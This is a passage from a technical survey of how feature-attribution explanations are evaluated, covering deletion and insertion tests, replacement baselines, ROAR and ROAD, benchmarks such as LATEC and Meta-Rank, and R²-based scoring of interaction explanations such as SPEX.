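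Deletion and insertion can also favour different orders. In the model 15 × max(x₁, x₂) + 6x₃ at (1, 1, 1), again with zeros as the replacement, either x₁ or x₂ is enough to produce the 15 units, like two synonyms in a film review. The Shapley value gives (7.5, 7.5, 6), while occlusion gives (0, 0, 6) because deleting only x₁ or only x₂ leaves the output unchanged.

| Order | Deletion score | Insertion score |
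|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ (Shapley value) | 9 | 17 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ (occlusion) | 10 | 16 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 12 | 19 |

The order with the best insertion score has the worst deletion score. Restoring x₁ and then x₃ raises the output fastest, because x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is there, whereas deleting x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output fastest.

No single order is best at every step of deletion here, because the best single feature to delete is x₃ but the best pair is x₁ and x₂. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) show that one order can be best throughout if the best set of each size contains the best set of the size below. They call this condition monotonicity and describe it as "arguably unrealistic for many real world models".

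### The replacement value changes the ranking

The earlier investment model, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, shows how the choice of replacement can decide the result. x₁ contributes $105,000 and x₂ contributes $10,000, so when the test replaces features with zeros, the best deletion order starts with x₁. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all give this order, while the gradient gives the opposite one. If the test instead adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to a feature, the average change in C is half the feature's weight, or 0.525 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, regardless of the amounts invested.

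Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that for any linear model, deletion with zeros favours methods that measure contributions, including RISE. They also argue that added noise favours the gradient and SmoothGrad, but the gradient's order is best only if the test measures the size of the change in either direction. Adding noise between 0 and 1 to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so deleting the features with the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score. With this kind of noise, the best order depends on the weights alone in both cases, so the choice between zeros and noise determines whether the test compares an explanation with contributions or with rates. This matches the split that Han and colleagues found in their experiment on a neural network.

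Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a common image classifier, with over 2,000 photographs. They used 11 replacements of four kinds:

- random noise
- a single value, such as zero or the mean
- values from nearby pixels, either averaged or shuffled
- versions of the image that keep only some of its spatial frequencies

The methods' deletion ranking changed considerably depending on the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a particular method. The insertion ranking was much more stable on ResNet50 but slightly unstable on a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

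In 2024, Blücher and colleagues proposed symmetric relevance gain as a remedy. It subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. In the running example, it is 6 − 0 = 6 for the order that starts with x₁ and 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 for the other. They found that this difference gave more consistent rankings than either score alone. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 methods and 10 replacements and found that the ranking still depended on the replacement. They thought the results differed because none of the replacements in the earlier test removed much of the information in the image.

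Some comparisons do hold when the replacement changes. Møller and colleagues calculated the same difference for three methods on the image classifier ConvNeXt, using noise, zeros and blurring. The order of the three methods stayed the same, but RISE's lead over Integrated Gradients fell from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blurring. The order of three methods also has far fewer ways to change than the order of 15.

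### Scores that remove different amounts of text

Deletion and insertion tests change the same number of features at each step for every method. Some newer tests for language models instead blank out words at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores. The number of words removed can therefore differ between methods, and the result depends on the whole distribution of scores, not just their order. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that this favors methods whose scores are high on average.

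The tests they examine are soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Each word has a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. The sufficiency test keeps word i with probability sᵢ, and the comprehensiveness test keeps it with probability 1 − sᵢ. Let D be the distance between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the change, and D₀ the distance when every word is blank. Then

- soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D)/D₀
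- soft comprehensiveness = D/D₀

Higher is better on both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. If an explanation gave every word a score of 1, the sufficiency test would keep the whole text and the comprehensiveness test would remove all of it. The explanation would get 1 on both tests, although it doesn't distinguish between any two words.

Huang and Chan found the same effect in practice when they explained how the language model Llama classifies film reviews:

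| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a word's internal representation to zero. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Random scores beat every established method in the table only because they left more of the review in place.

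Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose method A gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and method B gives them 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16. Before the correction, method A keeps 2 words on average and method B keeps 1.12. But B's scores are the squares of A's, so for any target π the correction makes the two sets of scores identical, and the methods tie. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

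With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency of the nine methods tested, on both Llama and a second language model, Mistral. The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring, because random scores still beat attention weights, Value Zeroing and ReAGent on one model, and the gradient and gradient times input on the other.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one model its lead depended on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. It scored 2.40 there, while no method scored above 0.82 on any of the other four datasets. Without that dataset, Value Zeroing and attention weights would have the highest averages, about 0.57, compared with 0.55 for Grad-ELLM. The correction also equalises the expected number of words but not how much information they carry.

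### Deleted features make unusual inputs

Blacking out thousands of pixels in a photograph produces an image unlike any in a classifier's training data. If the output drops, the model may have lost important information, or it may be reacting to the strange image. This can also affect comparisons between families. Occlusion with black patches measures how the model reacts to such patches, so a test that uses them probably favors it over methods that examine only the original image.

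In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution called remove and retrain, or ROAR. It deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest from both the training and the test images, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy falls. The altered test images are no longer unusual for the new model, because it was trained on images altered in the same way. But the analyst has to train new models for every attribution method, which takes a lot of computation.

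Retraining also means testing a different model from the one that needs explaining. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ in the running example are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1. The original model depends completely on x₁, since it outputs 0 without x₁. But after the analyst deletes x₁ from the data, a new model can use x₂ alone and predict just as well. ROAR would then find that x₁ doesn't matter, which is true of the data but not of the original model.

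In 2022, Rong and colleagues identified another weakness in ROAR, which could rank methods differently depending on whether it removed the most or the least important pixels first. They traced this to the shape of the deleted area. If an explanation marks the outline of a bird, the hole in the image is still shaped like a bird, and the new model can learn to recognise it. Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), needs no retraining. It fills each deleted pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which hides the outline.

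In tests on a limited set of models and datasets, ROAD gave the same ranking whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, checked whether this extends to other settings. They used ROAD to rank eight methods on two combinations of model and dataset, in both removal orders, and found that no two rankings had a correlation above 0.8. They also object that ROAD replaces the deleted pixels with real values, so some information may remain.

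Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image is by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Insertion begins with an image that contains no original pixels, and on average 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. This may explain why the insertion ranking was so stable, since any method that quickly makes the image look normal again scores well on insertion, whatever replaces the missing pixels. The stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that insertion measures faithfulness.

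They also found a trade-off among existing replacements, with those that removed more information producing more unusual images. An image generator that fills the gap with realistic content doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Deletion should remove the snow, but a generator is likely to fill the gap with more snow and so restore what the model uses.

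Picard and colleagues propose making a replacement image for each model, using an optimiser to adjust it until the activations before the model's last layer are close to zero. This gave a better trade-off than the existing replacements, but that doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct. The optimiser may also fail to find the best image.

### Methods trained on the test itself

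Gradient and Shapley methods were not designed to produce the order with the best deletion or insertion score. Recent methods train a neural network, the explainer, to do so. This training is difficult because sorting has no useful derivative. A tiny change in the scores either leaves the order alone or swaps two features. Schinagl and colleagues replace the sorted list with a soft version in which each part of the image can partly occupy several ranks, so the explainer can learn by gradient descent to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score.

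The attribution method AHA explained a vision transformer's predictions on 50,000 photographs. Its average difference between insertion and deletion scores was 0.473, compared with 0.369 for Integrated Gradients and 0.496 for TIS, which removes groups of image patches. Three further training steps on each test image raised AHA's result to 0.527, the highest of all. Those steps optimise nearly the same quantity that the test then measures on the same image.

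Ra-NEM, the method of Møller and colleagues, trains its explainer to choose the best k pixels for randomly chosen values of k. The training uses zeros, blurring and noise as replacements, and the main test uses zeros for deletion and blurring for insertion. Averaged over four image classifiers, Ra-NEM had a difference of 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for the gradient. It took 0.004 seconds per explanation, against almost 13 for RISE. On the classifier VGG16, however, Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE.

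Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to ten faithfulness measures in *DeepFaith*. They generate explanations with existing methods, discard any that score poorly on even one measure, and train the explainer to imitate the rest. A second training objective raises the correlation between summed scores and actual drops in output. The explainer had the best average rank on the same ten measures in ten of 12 image, text and table tasks, and tied for best in the other two. But the comparison disadvantaged surrogates and KernelSHAP, which received only 10 samples per explanation, compared with LIME's default of 1,000.

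Guo and colleagues also prove that a single explanation can be optimal on all ten measures if there is one whose summed scores have the highest possible correlation with the drops for every collection of feature sets. This condition fails even for the simple model 15 × max(x₁, x₂) + 6x₃. Deleting x₁, x₃ or both lowers the output by 0, 6 and 6 respectively, so a perfect correlation requires x₁ to have a score of 0. By the same argument, x₂ must have a score of 0. But deleting x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output by 15, while deleting x₁ alone lowers it by 0. Both deletions would have a summed score of 0, so the correlation can't be perfect.

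When an explainer is trained on the removal test, a high score shows that it has learned to find removal orders that change the output quickly, which could include orders that exploit oddities of the model. Schinagl and colleagues warn that an explainer trained on single pixels could learn to target weaknesses in the model's architecture, so they train on square regions of varying size and penalise isolated high scores. Ra-NEM's explanations changed almost completely when Møller and colleagues randomised the explained model's weights, which provides some reassurance that the explanations depend on the model.

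Trained explainers are still useful for comparing families because they show what score is achievable. Integrated Gradients' score of 0.374 is hard to interpret alone, but Ra-NEM's 0.494 shows that much better feature orders exist under the same test. The gap does not make Integrated Gradients worse at measuring how much each feature contributed, because Ra-NEM does not measure this. Møller and colleagues state that the size of Ra-NEM's scores has no meaning beyond the order. A bank that needs to know how many points a late payment took off an applicant's score could not get that number from Ra-NEM.

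### Do benchmarks agree on a best family?

Several large benchmarks combine many settings to reduce the influence of any one. Duan and colleagues built Meta-Rank from 26 test cases, which combine six image classifiers, four datasets and two orders of removal. All eight methods it ranks pass a signal back through the network, so it can't compare gradient methods with Shapley or surrogate methods.

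Even among these related methods, the rankings often changed. Duan and colleagues compared nine combinations of model and dataset in detail and counted a correlation above 0.8 as strong. The rankings correlated strongly in only 2 of 18 comparisons when the model changed, in 5 of 18 when the dataset changed, and in none of 9 when the least important pixels were removed first instead of the most important. Only the stage of training made little difference.

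On Meta-Rank's overall leaderboard, gradient times input ranks first (2.32), Integrated Gradients second (2.07) and the plain gradient fourth (−0.05). The scores are on a log-odds scale, so the gap between the top two means that gradient times input would beat Integrated Gradients in about 56% of cases.

A benchmark called LATEC covers more of the families. Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, used it to compare 17 methods with 20 measures on photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe an object by points on its surface. Eleven of the measures concern faithfulness, and at least six of these are removal tests. The average faithfulness ranks, where 1 is best, include:

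| Method | Images (17 methods) | Scans (17 methods) | Point clouds (14 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.7 | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |

LIME has the worst average rank of all 17 methods on images and the best of all 14 on point clouds. This difference may have little to do with surrogates as such, because on images and scans LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions, and Klein and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on how the analyst draws those regions. Within the Shapley family, DeepLIFT SHAP has the best average rank on images and KernelSHAP the second worst, although both approximate Shapley values. A method's family is therefore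 a poor predictor of how it will do.

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it ranks consistently high on faithfulness and stability. The table supports this for images and scans, but on point clouds its faithfulness rank of 8.0 is slightly worse than the midpoint of 7.5. The averages also hide overlap between the measures. On the scans, three of the eleven faithfulness measures produced the same ranking of all 17 methods, so the average counts that ranking three times.

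Individual measures often contradict each other, even when they are all removal tests. On images, occlusion came third on region perturbation, which removes patches in order of importance, but fifteenth on deletion. Integrated Gradients came first on deletion but twelfth on ROAD. Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks under different measures varied less than random ranks would. For faithfulness on images, this was true in 44% of cases on average, ranging from none for occlusion to all for Expected Gradients. Tomsett and colleagues had already warned in 2019, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, that such measures can be unreliable and inconsistent with one another.

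In a newer benchmark, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) tested the stability, but not the faithfulness, of Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME on about 70,000 images. They rotated, shifted, brightened or compressed each image, or added noise, and compared the explanations before and after the change, keeping only the cases where the predicted class stayed the same. Grad-CAM was the most stable. On LATEC's stability measures for images, however, Grad-CAM has an average rank of 6.5, behind Expected Gradients at 4.2, which Klein and colleagues treat as the same method as GradientSHAP.

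LATEC measures stability under small changes to the input, while the newer benchmark includes rotations of 15 degrees and shifts of 20 pixels. When the object in a photograph moves, a correct explanation should move with it, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison counts this as instability. This probably penalizes coarse maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, less than finely detailed ones.

The benchmarks agree most on a comparison within the gradient family. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients rank above the plain gradient in Meta-Rank and on all three kinds of data in LATEC, and Integrated Gradients also beats the plain gradient in the Ra-NEM experiments. The linear case predicts this for tests that replace features with a fixed value, because such tests measure contributions. The result is therefore no reason to prefer these methods for questions about small changes.

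## How can interaction explanations be scored against single-feature explanations?

Deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation all need one score per feature, but an interaction explanation also scores sets of features. In the running example, f = 3x₁ + 6x₁x₂² at (1, 1), the Harsanyi dividends are 3 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 6 for the pair. These numbers don't determine a deletion order, because the order depends on how the analyst splits the pair's 6 between the two features.

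Explanations also differ in size. For 20 features, a single-feature explanation has 20 scores, and one that adds every pair has 210. The larger explanation may fit the model better only because it has more numbers to adjust. To handle these problems, some researchers turn every explanation into predictions of the model's output when features are missing. Others reduce every explanation to a list of words and compare lists of the same length.

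### Predicting the output for every mask

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, imagine a doctor whose AI system recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1, 1 and 2 units to three test results. The doctor would expect the system to recommend 2 units if the third result were removed. If it then recommends 3, the explanation was misleading, even though its scores add up to 4.

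An analyst can run this check on any explanation by writing it as a function g of masks. For single-feature scores, g is an intercept plus the scores of the features present. For Harsanyi dividends, g also adds the score of every set whose members are all present. The analyst draws masks at random, keeping each feature with probability 1/2, and calculates

R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ (f(z) − m)²

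Here f(z) is the model's output for mask z and m is the average output over all masks. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always predicting m, and negative for worse ones. Unlike infidelity, R² has no units, so analysts can average it over different inputs.

The running example has four masks, with an average output of 3:

| Explanation | Both present | x₁ only | x₂ only | Neither | R² |
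|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | |
| Harsanyi dividends | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best additive fit | 7.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 8.3 | 4.3 | 1.3 | −2.7 | 0.79 |
| Shapley value | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | −1 |

The best additive fit has the same scores as the Shapley value, (6, 3), but its intercept is −1.5, while the Shapley value's is 0, the output at the baseline. The Shapley value is designed to divide a total, so its predictions are exact when all features are present or all are absent, but its errors are larger than the fit's when only some are present. With more than two features, the scores usually differ too.

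The choice of intercept matters even more for occlusion. If the analyst starts from the output of 9 at the input and subtracts the scores of the missing features, occlusion's R² rises from −1 to 0.33. With the best possible intercept, occlusion reaches 0.5 and Integrated Gradients reaches 0.80. A fair comparison should therefore fit an intercept for every method, or at least report the intercept used.

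### Separating avoidable from unavoidable error

Zhang and colleagues prove that an explanation can't simultaneously be readable, use the same function for every mask, and match the model on every mask. This is because a function that matches the model on every mask is the model, which is too complicated to read. They therefore propose the truthful gap, a measure that counts only errors on terms the explanation could have included.

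The calculation uses a Fourier expansion, which has one term per set of features. Let s be +1 for a feature that is present and −1 for one that is absent. The running example becomes

f = 3 + 3s₁ + 1.5s₂ + 1.5s₁s₂

The mean squared error of an explanation is the sum of the squared differences between its coefficients and those of the function being explained. The Shapley value corresponds to 4.5 + 3s₁ + 1.5s₂, so its error is 1.5² = 2.25 for the constant plus another 2.25 for the missing pair term. Every single-feature explanation has this pair-term error. If the analyst counts only the constant and the single features as readable, the truthful gap is 0 for the best additive fit, 2.25 for the Shapley value and 2.75 for Integrated Gradients.

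Zhang and colleagues counted all sets of up to three features as readable, which does penalise single-feature methods for missing interactions. They compared methods from all four families on film reviews, masking whole sentences, and on photographs, masking 16 regions. Lower is better:

| Method | Scores for | Reviews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Single features | 5.34 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | Single features | 1.39 | 2.02 |
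| Integrated Gradients | Single features | 1.44 | 1.85 |
| Integrated Hessians | Up to pairs | 1.95 | 175.37 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Up to pairs | 7.01 | 0.47 |
| Faith-Shap | Up to pairs | 15.53 | 0.43 |
| Harmonica | Up to triples | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Faith-Shap extends the Shapley value to sets by fitting a function with Shapley weights. Harmonica, the method that Zhang and colleagues recommend, fits the readable terms directly to random masks, so its lead comes mostly from its design. The results for the other methods are more informative, because they show that having more scores doesn't guarantee a better fit. On reviews, all three established interaction methods had more scores than SHAP and Integrated Gradients but did worse.

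### Results on language models

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) applied R² to much longer inputs. Its method assumes that only a few Fourier terms are large. It chooses masks according to an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from a noisy channel. It then decodes the model's outputs to find which sets of features have large terms, without listing every possible set.

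The tests used three datasets:

- 160 film reviews, which a small DistilBERT classifier rated as positive or negative
- 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles
- 100 questions from DROP, which require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a paragraph

Kang and colleagues fitted every method to a fixed number of masks, calculated its R² on 10,000 random test masks per input, and averaged the results over inputs. The features were sentences in HotpotQA and words elsewhere. Llama-3.2-3B answered the questions, and the output to predict for them was how likely the model was to give its original answer after masking.

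The comparison included the Banzhaf value, which resembles the Shapley value but gives equal weight to every set of other features. Faith-Banzhaf extends it to larger sets. The results for reviews of different lengths were:

| Explanation | 8–15 words | 16–31 words | 32–63 words | 1,024–2,047 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEX | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, up to pairs | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | Not feasible |
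| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 | Not feasible |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0.72 | 0.46 | −0.30 | Not feasible |
| Banzhaf value | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.62 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −17.31 |

SPEX's lead was less consistent on HotpotQA. On inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf with triples scored 0.72 and SPEX scored 0.67. For longer inputs, where the only feasible alternatives were single-feature methods, SPEX had the highest R² on all three datasets.

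SHAP's score of −17.31 may be so low because, as Kang and colleagues point out, Shapley values only have to add up to the output for the full text. Suppose the output is 10 for the full text and 0 for the empty one, and over random masks it averages 8 with a standard deviation of 1. The Shapley predictions average 5, halfway between the full-text and empty-text outputs. Their mean squared error is therefore at least 3² = 9, so R² can't be higher than 1 − 9 = −8. The effect can be severe in long texts because nearly every random mask removes about half the words, which may leave little variation in the output. Sampling error in the Shapley estimates may also have contributed.

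The test also favors methods fitted to the kind of masks it uses. Kang and colleagues fitted the Banzhaf methods to uniformly random masks and tested on the same kind, while LIME gives more weight to masks that remove few words. Uniformly random masks remove about half the words on average, so errors on them matter little to a user who wants to know the effect of deleting one or two words. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by limiting how many features a mask could remove and reporting the error for each limit. On photographs, Harmonica beat every other method only when the masks could remove more than one region.

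The perfect score for short reviews is weak evidence of how well the explanations predict on new masks, because the fitting masks probably included almost all the test masks. A review of 11 words has only 2,048 possible masks, and Kang and colleagues used about 16,000 to fit each explanation.

They also ran a removal test adapted to interactions. For each number r, the analyst uses the explanation's function g to pick the r features whose joint removal should change the output most, then measures the actual change. The sets don't have to follow a single ranking of features, as they do in ordinary deletion. In the earlier model 15 × max(x₁, x₂) + 6x₃, an interaction explanation can select x₃ for r = 1 and x₁ and x₂ for r = 2. On HotpotQA and DROP inputs with 32 to 63 features, removing the sets chosen with SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen with any other method. On film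 reviews, SPEX did about as well as methods that score pairs.

### Charging for complexity

Testing on new masks already penalises needless terms to some extent, because an explanation with too many terms fits noise. *LIT-LVM* (2025), which presents a method for linear models with interactions, was motivated partly by this problem and notes that feature pairs often outnumber data points. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, more than ten times the number of masks SPEX used for it. In Kang and colleagues' tests on reviews of 16 to 31 words, adding triples to Shapley-Taylor lowered its average R² from 0.46 to −710.85.

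Testing an explanation on new masks doesn't measure how readable it is. SPEX kept an average of 370 terms for reviews of only 8 to 15 words. For the longest reviews, it kept only 82 terms, while the Banzhaf value scored each word separately, giving more than 1,000 scores. SPEX still had the higher R² on those reviews (0.71 against 0.59), so its advantage there can't come from having more terms.

Counting terms is less neutral than it seems, because the count depends on what a term means. In the running example, suppose that each explanation may use an intercept and one other term:

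- a term for x₁ alone gives an R² of 0.67
- a term that applies when both features are present gives 0.89
- the Fourier term s₁s₂ gives 0.17

The second option beats the best additive fit, which has two terms and an R² of 0.83. An effect that occurs only when ten words are all present takes one Harsanyi dividend to represent but 1,024 Fourier terms. A limit on the number of terms can therefore favor one kind of interaction explanation over another.

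Another option is to penalize an explanation for its order, the number of features in its largest set. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which explains how a learning algorithm's settings affect its performance, reports R² separately for each maximum order. In most of its cases, R² was close to 1 once sets of three were included. Reporting R² this way lets readers decide whether the extra fit justifies the extra complexity, without the analyst having to choose how to weigh one against the other.

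Interaction order alone can be a poor guide to difficulty. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies how hard it is to find the fewest features that guarantee a prediction in models that add up functions of small sets of features. This is computationally hard even when every set is small, but it becomes manageable at any order if the overlapping sets form small separate groups. People may also have difficulty with many pairs that share features, though the result covers only computation.

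Explanations can also be compared by how many times the analyst must run the model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first fit an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, then extract the interactions from the trees. This works because large interactions in language models usually come with large terms for their subsets, a pattern that trees find easily. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for the same R², and about 200 terms were enough on the two tasks where they checked this.

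Every method in the comparison used the same number of masks, between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n for n features, or 4,096 to 16,384 masks for 256 words. SPEX was competitive with LASSO, a linear fit that sets many scores to zero, only near the top of this range. ProxySPEX did better than LASSO even with few masks and kept improving after LASSO had levelled off. So whether interactions improve the fit can depend on the number of masks as well as on the model.

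R² measures how well the scores predict the model, which is different from how accurately an estimator calculates them. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, ProxySHAP, with others mainly by relative error, which is the squared difference from the exact interaction scores divided by the sum of the squared exact scores. ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method across 54 datasets. This shows that it calculates the interactions well, but not that they predict the model well. In the running example, the exact Shapley values have a relative error of 0 but an R² of only 0.67.

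Accurate estimation also becomes harder as sets grow. ProxySHAP can correct the errors of its fitted trees, but Thies and colleagues advise doing so only when the number of features, n, is below 30, or with far more than n^(k−1) masks for sets of up to k features. For triples among 60 features, that means far more than 3,600 masks. They had no exact scores for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, so they used R² and the area between the insertion and deletion curves. ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX on both.

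### Comparing the same number of words

The second approach works for explanations that don't imply numerical predictions. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations that score single tokens (words or parts of words), pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring tokens).

One top-ranked span pair can contain many tokens, so removing it changes the text more than removing one top-ranked token. Sun and colleagues therefore count the distinct tokens in the top k span pairs and remove that many tokens for every type of explanation. If the top span pair contains eight tokens, they remove the eight highest-scoring tokens when testing a single-token explanation, and enough of the highest-scoring token pairs to reach eight tokens when testing a token-pair explanation.

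The framework covers four properties:

- Faithfulness, through versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that count how often the predicted label changes when the chosen tokens are removed, and how often it stays the same when only they remain. Higher is better on both.
- Agreement with the parts of the text that human annotators marked as important.
- Simulatability, which is how much the explanations help a second model to reproduce the first model's predictions.
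- Complexity, measured by entropy, which is low when a few scores are much larger than the rest.

Sun and colleagues tested two language models, BERT and BART, on two datasets. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in FEVER is to check a claim against evidence. They built each type of explanation from Shapley values, from attention weights, and from Integrated Gradients or a related method, which gave 12 comparisons across the models and datasets.

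Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the twelve comparisons, and token pairs had the best in the other five. Span pairs had the best sufficiency in seven and the best simulatability in nine, where they raised the second model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 7.9 points. Both kinds of pair matched the human annotations better than single tokens, which often did worse than random choices.

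This split may arise because spans include neighbouring words that the model doesn't need. Removing those words has little effect, which lowers comprehensiveness, but keeping them leaves a more natural text, which helps sufficiency. On FEVER, however, token pairs and span pairs did little or no better than random tokens even on sufficiency. Sun and colleagues formed the spans by clustering token pairs and averaging their scores, so the weak results may be due to the clustering rather than to span explanations in general.

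Entropy doesn't penalize higher-order interactions. In the running example, the Shapley scores (6, 3) and the Harsanyi dividends (3, 0, 6) both have an entropy of 0.64, even though the largest dividend belongs to a pair of features. Integrated Gradients has a slightly higher entropy, 0.69, because its scores are more equal.

### What single-feature scores leave out

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their framework flattens interactions into lists of tokens. An explanation that scores two words separately and one that scores them only as a pair lead to the same words being removed, so faithfulness scores can't show which explanation is right. The same problem arises when an analyst converts set scores into feature scores to use an existing measure. *H-Sets* (2026), for example, uses faithfulness correlation to compare its sets of pixels with Integrated Gradients. That measure doesn't directly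 test whether a method identifies which pixels work together.

Kang and colleagues give formulas for such conversions. To get a feature's Shapley value, the analyst takes the Fourier coefficients of all sets of odd size that contain the feature, divides each by the size of its set, and doubles the sum. In the running example, this gives 2 × 3 = 6 for x₁ and 2 × 1.5 = 3 for x₂. The sum excludes the pair's coefficient because a pair has an even size. The additive function 3 + 3s₁ + 1.5s₂ therefore has the same Shapley values as the model with the interaction. The conversion can't be reversed, and here it lowers R² from 1 to 0.67.

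Single-feature scores can mislead a reader because they leave out interactions. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-feature methods gave positive scores to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identified the double negative. Kang and colleagues also gave Llama a puzzle about a trolley heading away from the people on the track, which it answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. The puzzle's final sentence is an irrelevant remark about physical strain. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in that sentence, while the SHAP scores were mixed. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This is a single example, but it shows how an explanation can lead to a prediction that an analyst can check.

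### Checking that the interactions are real

An explanation can have a high R² even if its sets aren't ones a person would recognise. Kang and colleagues therefore checked how many of the sentences in each method's top ten interactions human annotators had considered necessary for answering a HotpotQA question. SPEX did best. But the annotations are a plain list of sentences, so three necessary sentences listed separately would score as well as one interaction between all three. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) make a similar criticism and add that researchers still find SPEX's interactions hard to interpret. Yu also co-authored the SPEX paper.

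A stricter test needs a model whose interactions are known. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small neural networks to recognise strings from artificial languages without error. In one language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest don't matter, so the only relevant interaction is between those two. In another, two types of brackets must be correctly nested, so each bracket should interact most with its partner.

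The test ranks the interactions of each relevant symbol and records where its partner comes, from 0 for last to 1 for first. Random scores give about 0.5. The results depended heavily on the baseline:

| Method | Identical symbols: zeros | Identical symbols: valid strings | Identical symbols: invalid strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
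| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

Group ablation removes two symbols together and measures the change in output. Archipelago instead keeps only the symbols in a set. "Other type" means swapping round and square brackets, which keeps the nesting intact. The two Shapley methods were the most reliable, but even they were only slightly better than chance on brackets when the baseline was zeros. The plain second derivative, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93 on identical symbols and 0.41 on brackets.

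In the bracket test, a network could classify every string correctly by counting brackets of each type and ignoring how they are nested, because Jumelet and Zuidema made each invalid string by changing one bracket in a valid one. That change always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type. The perfect scores suggest that this network did learn the nesting, since counting gives little reason to single out a bracket's partner. But in a similar test, a low score could mean that the network had learned a different rule, not that the explanation was wrong.

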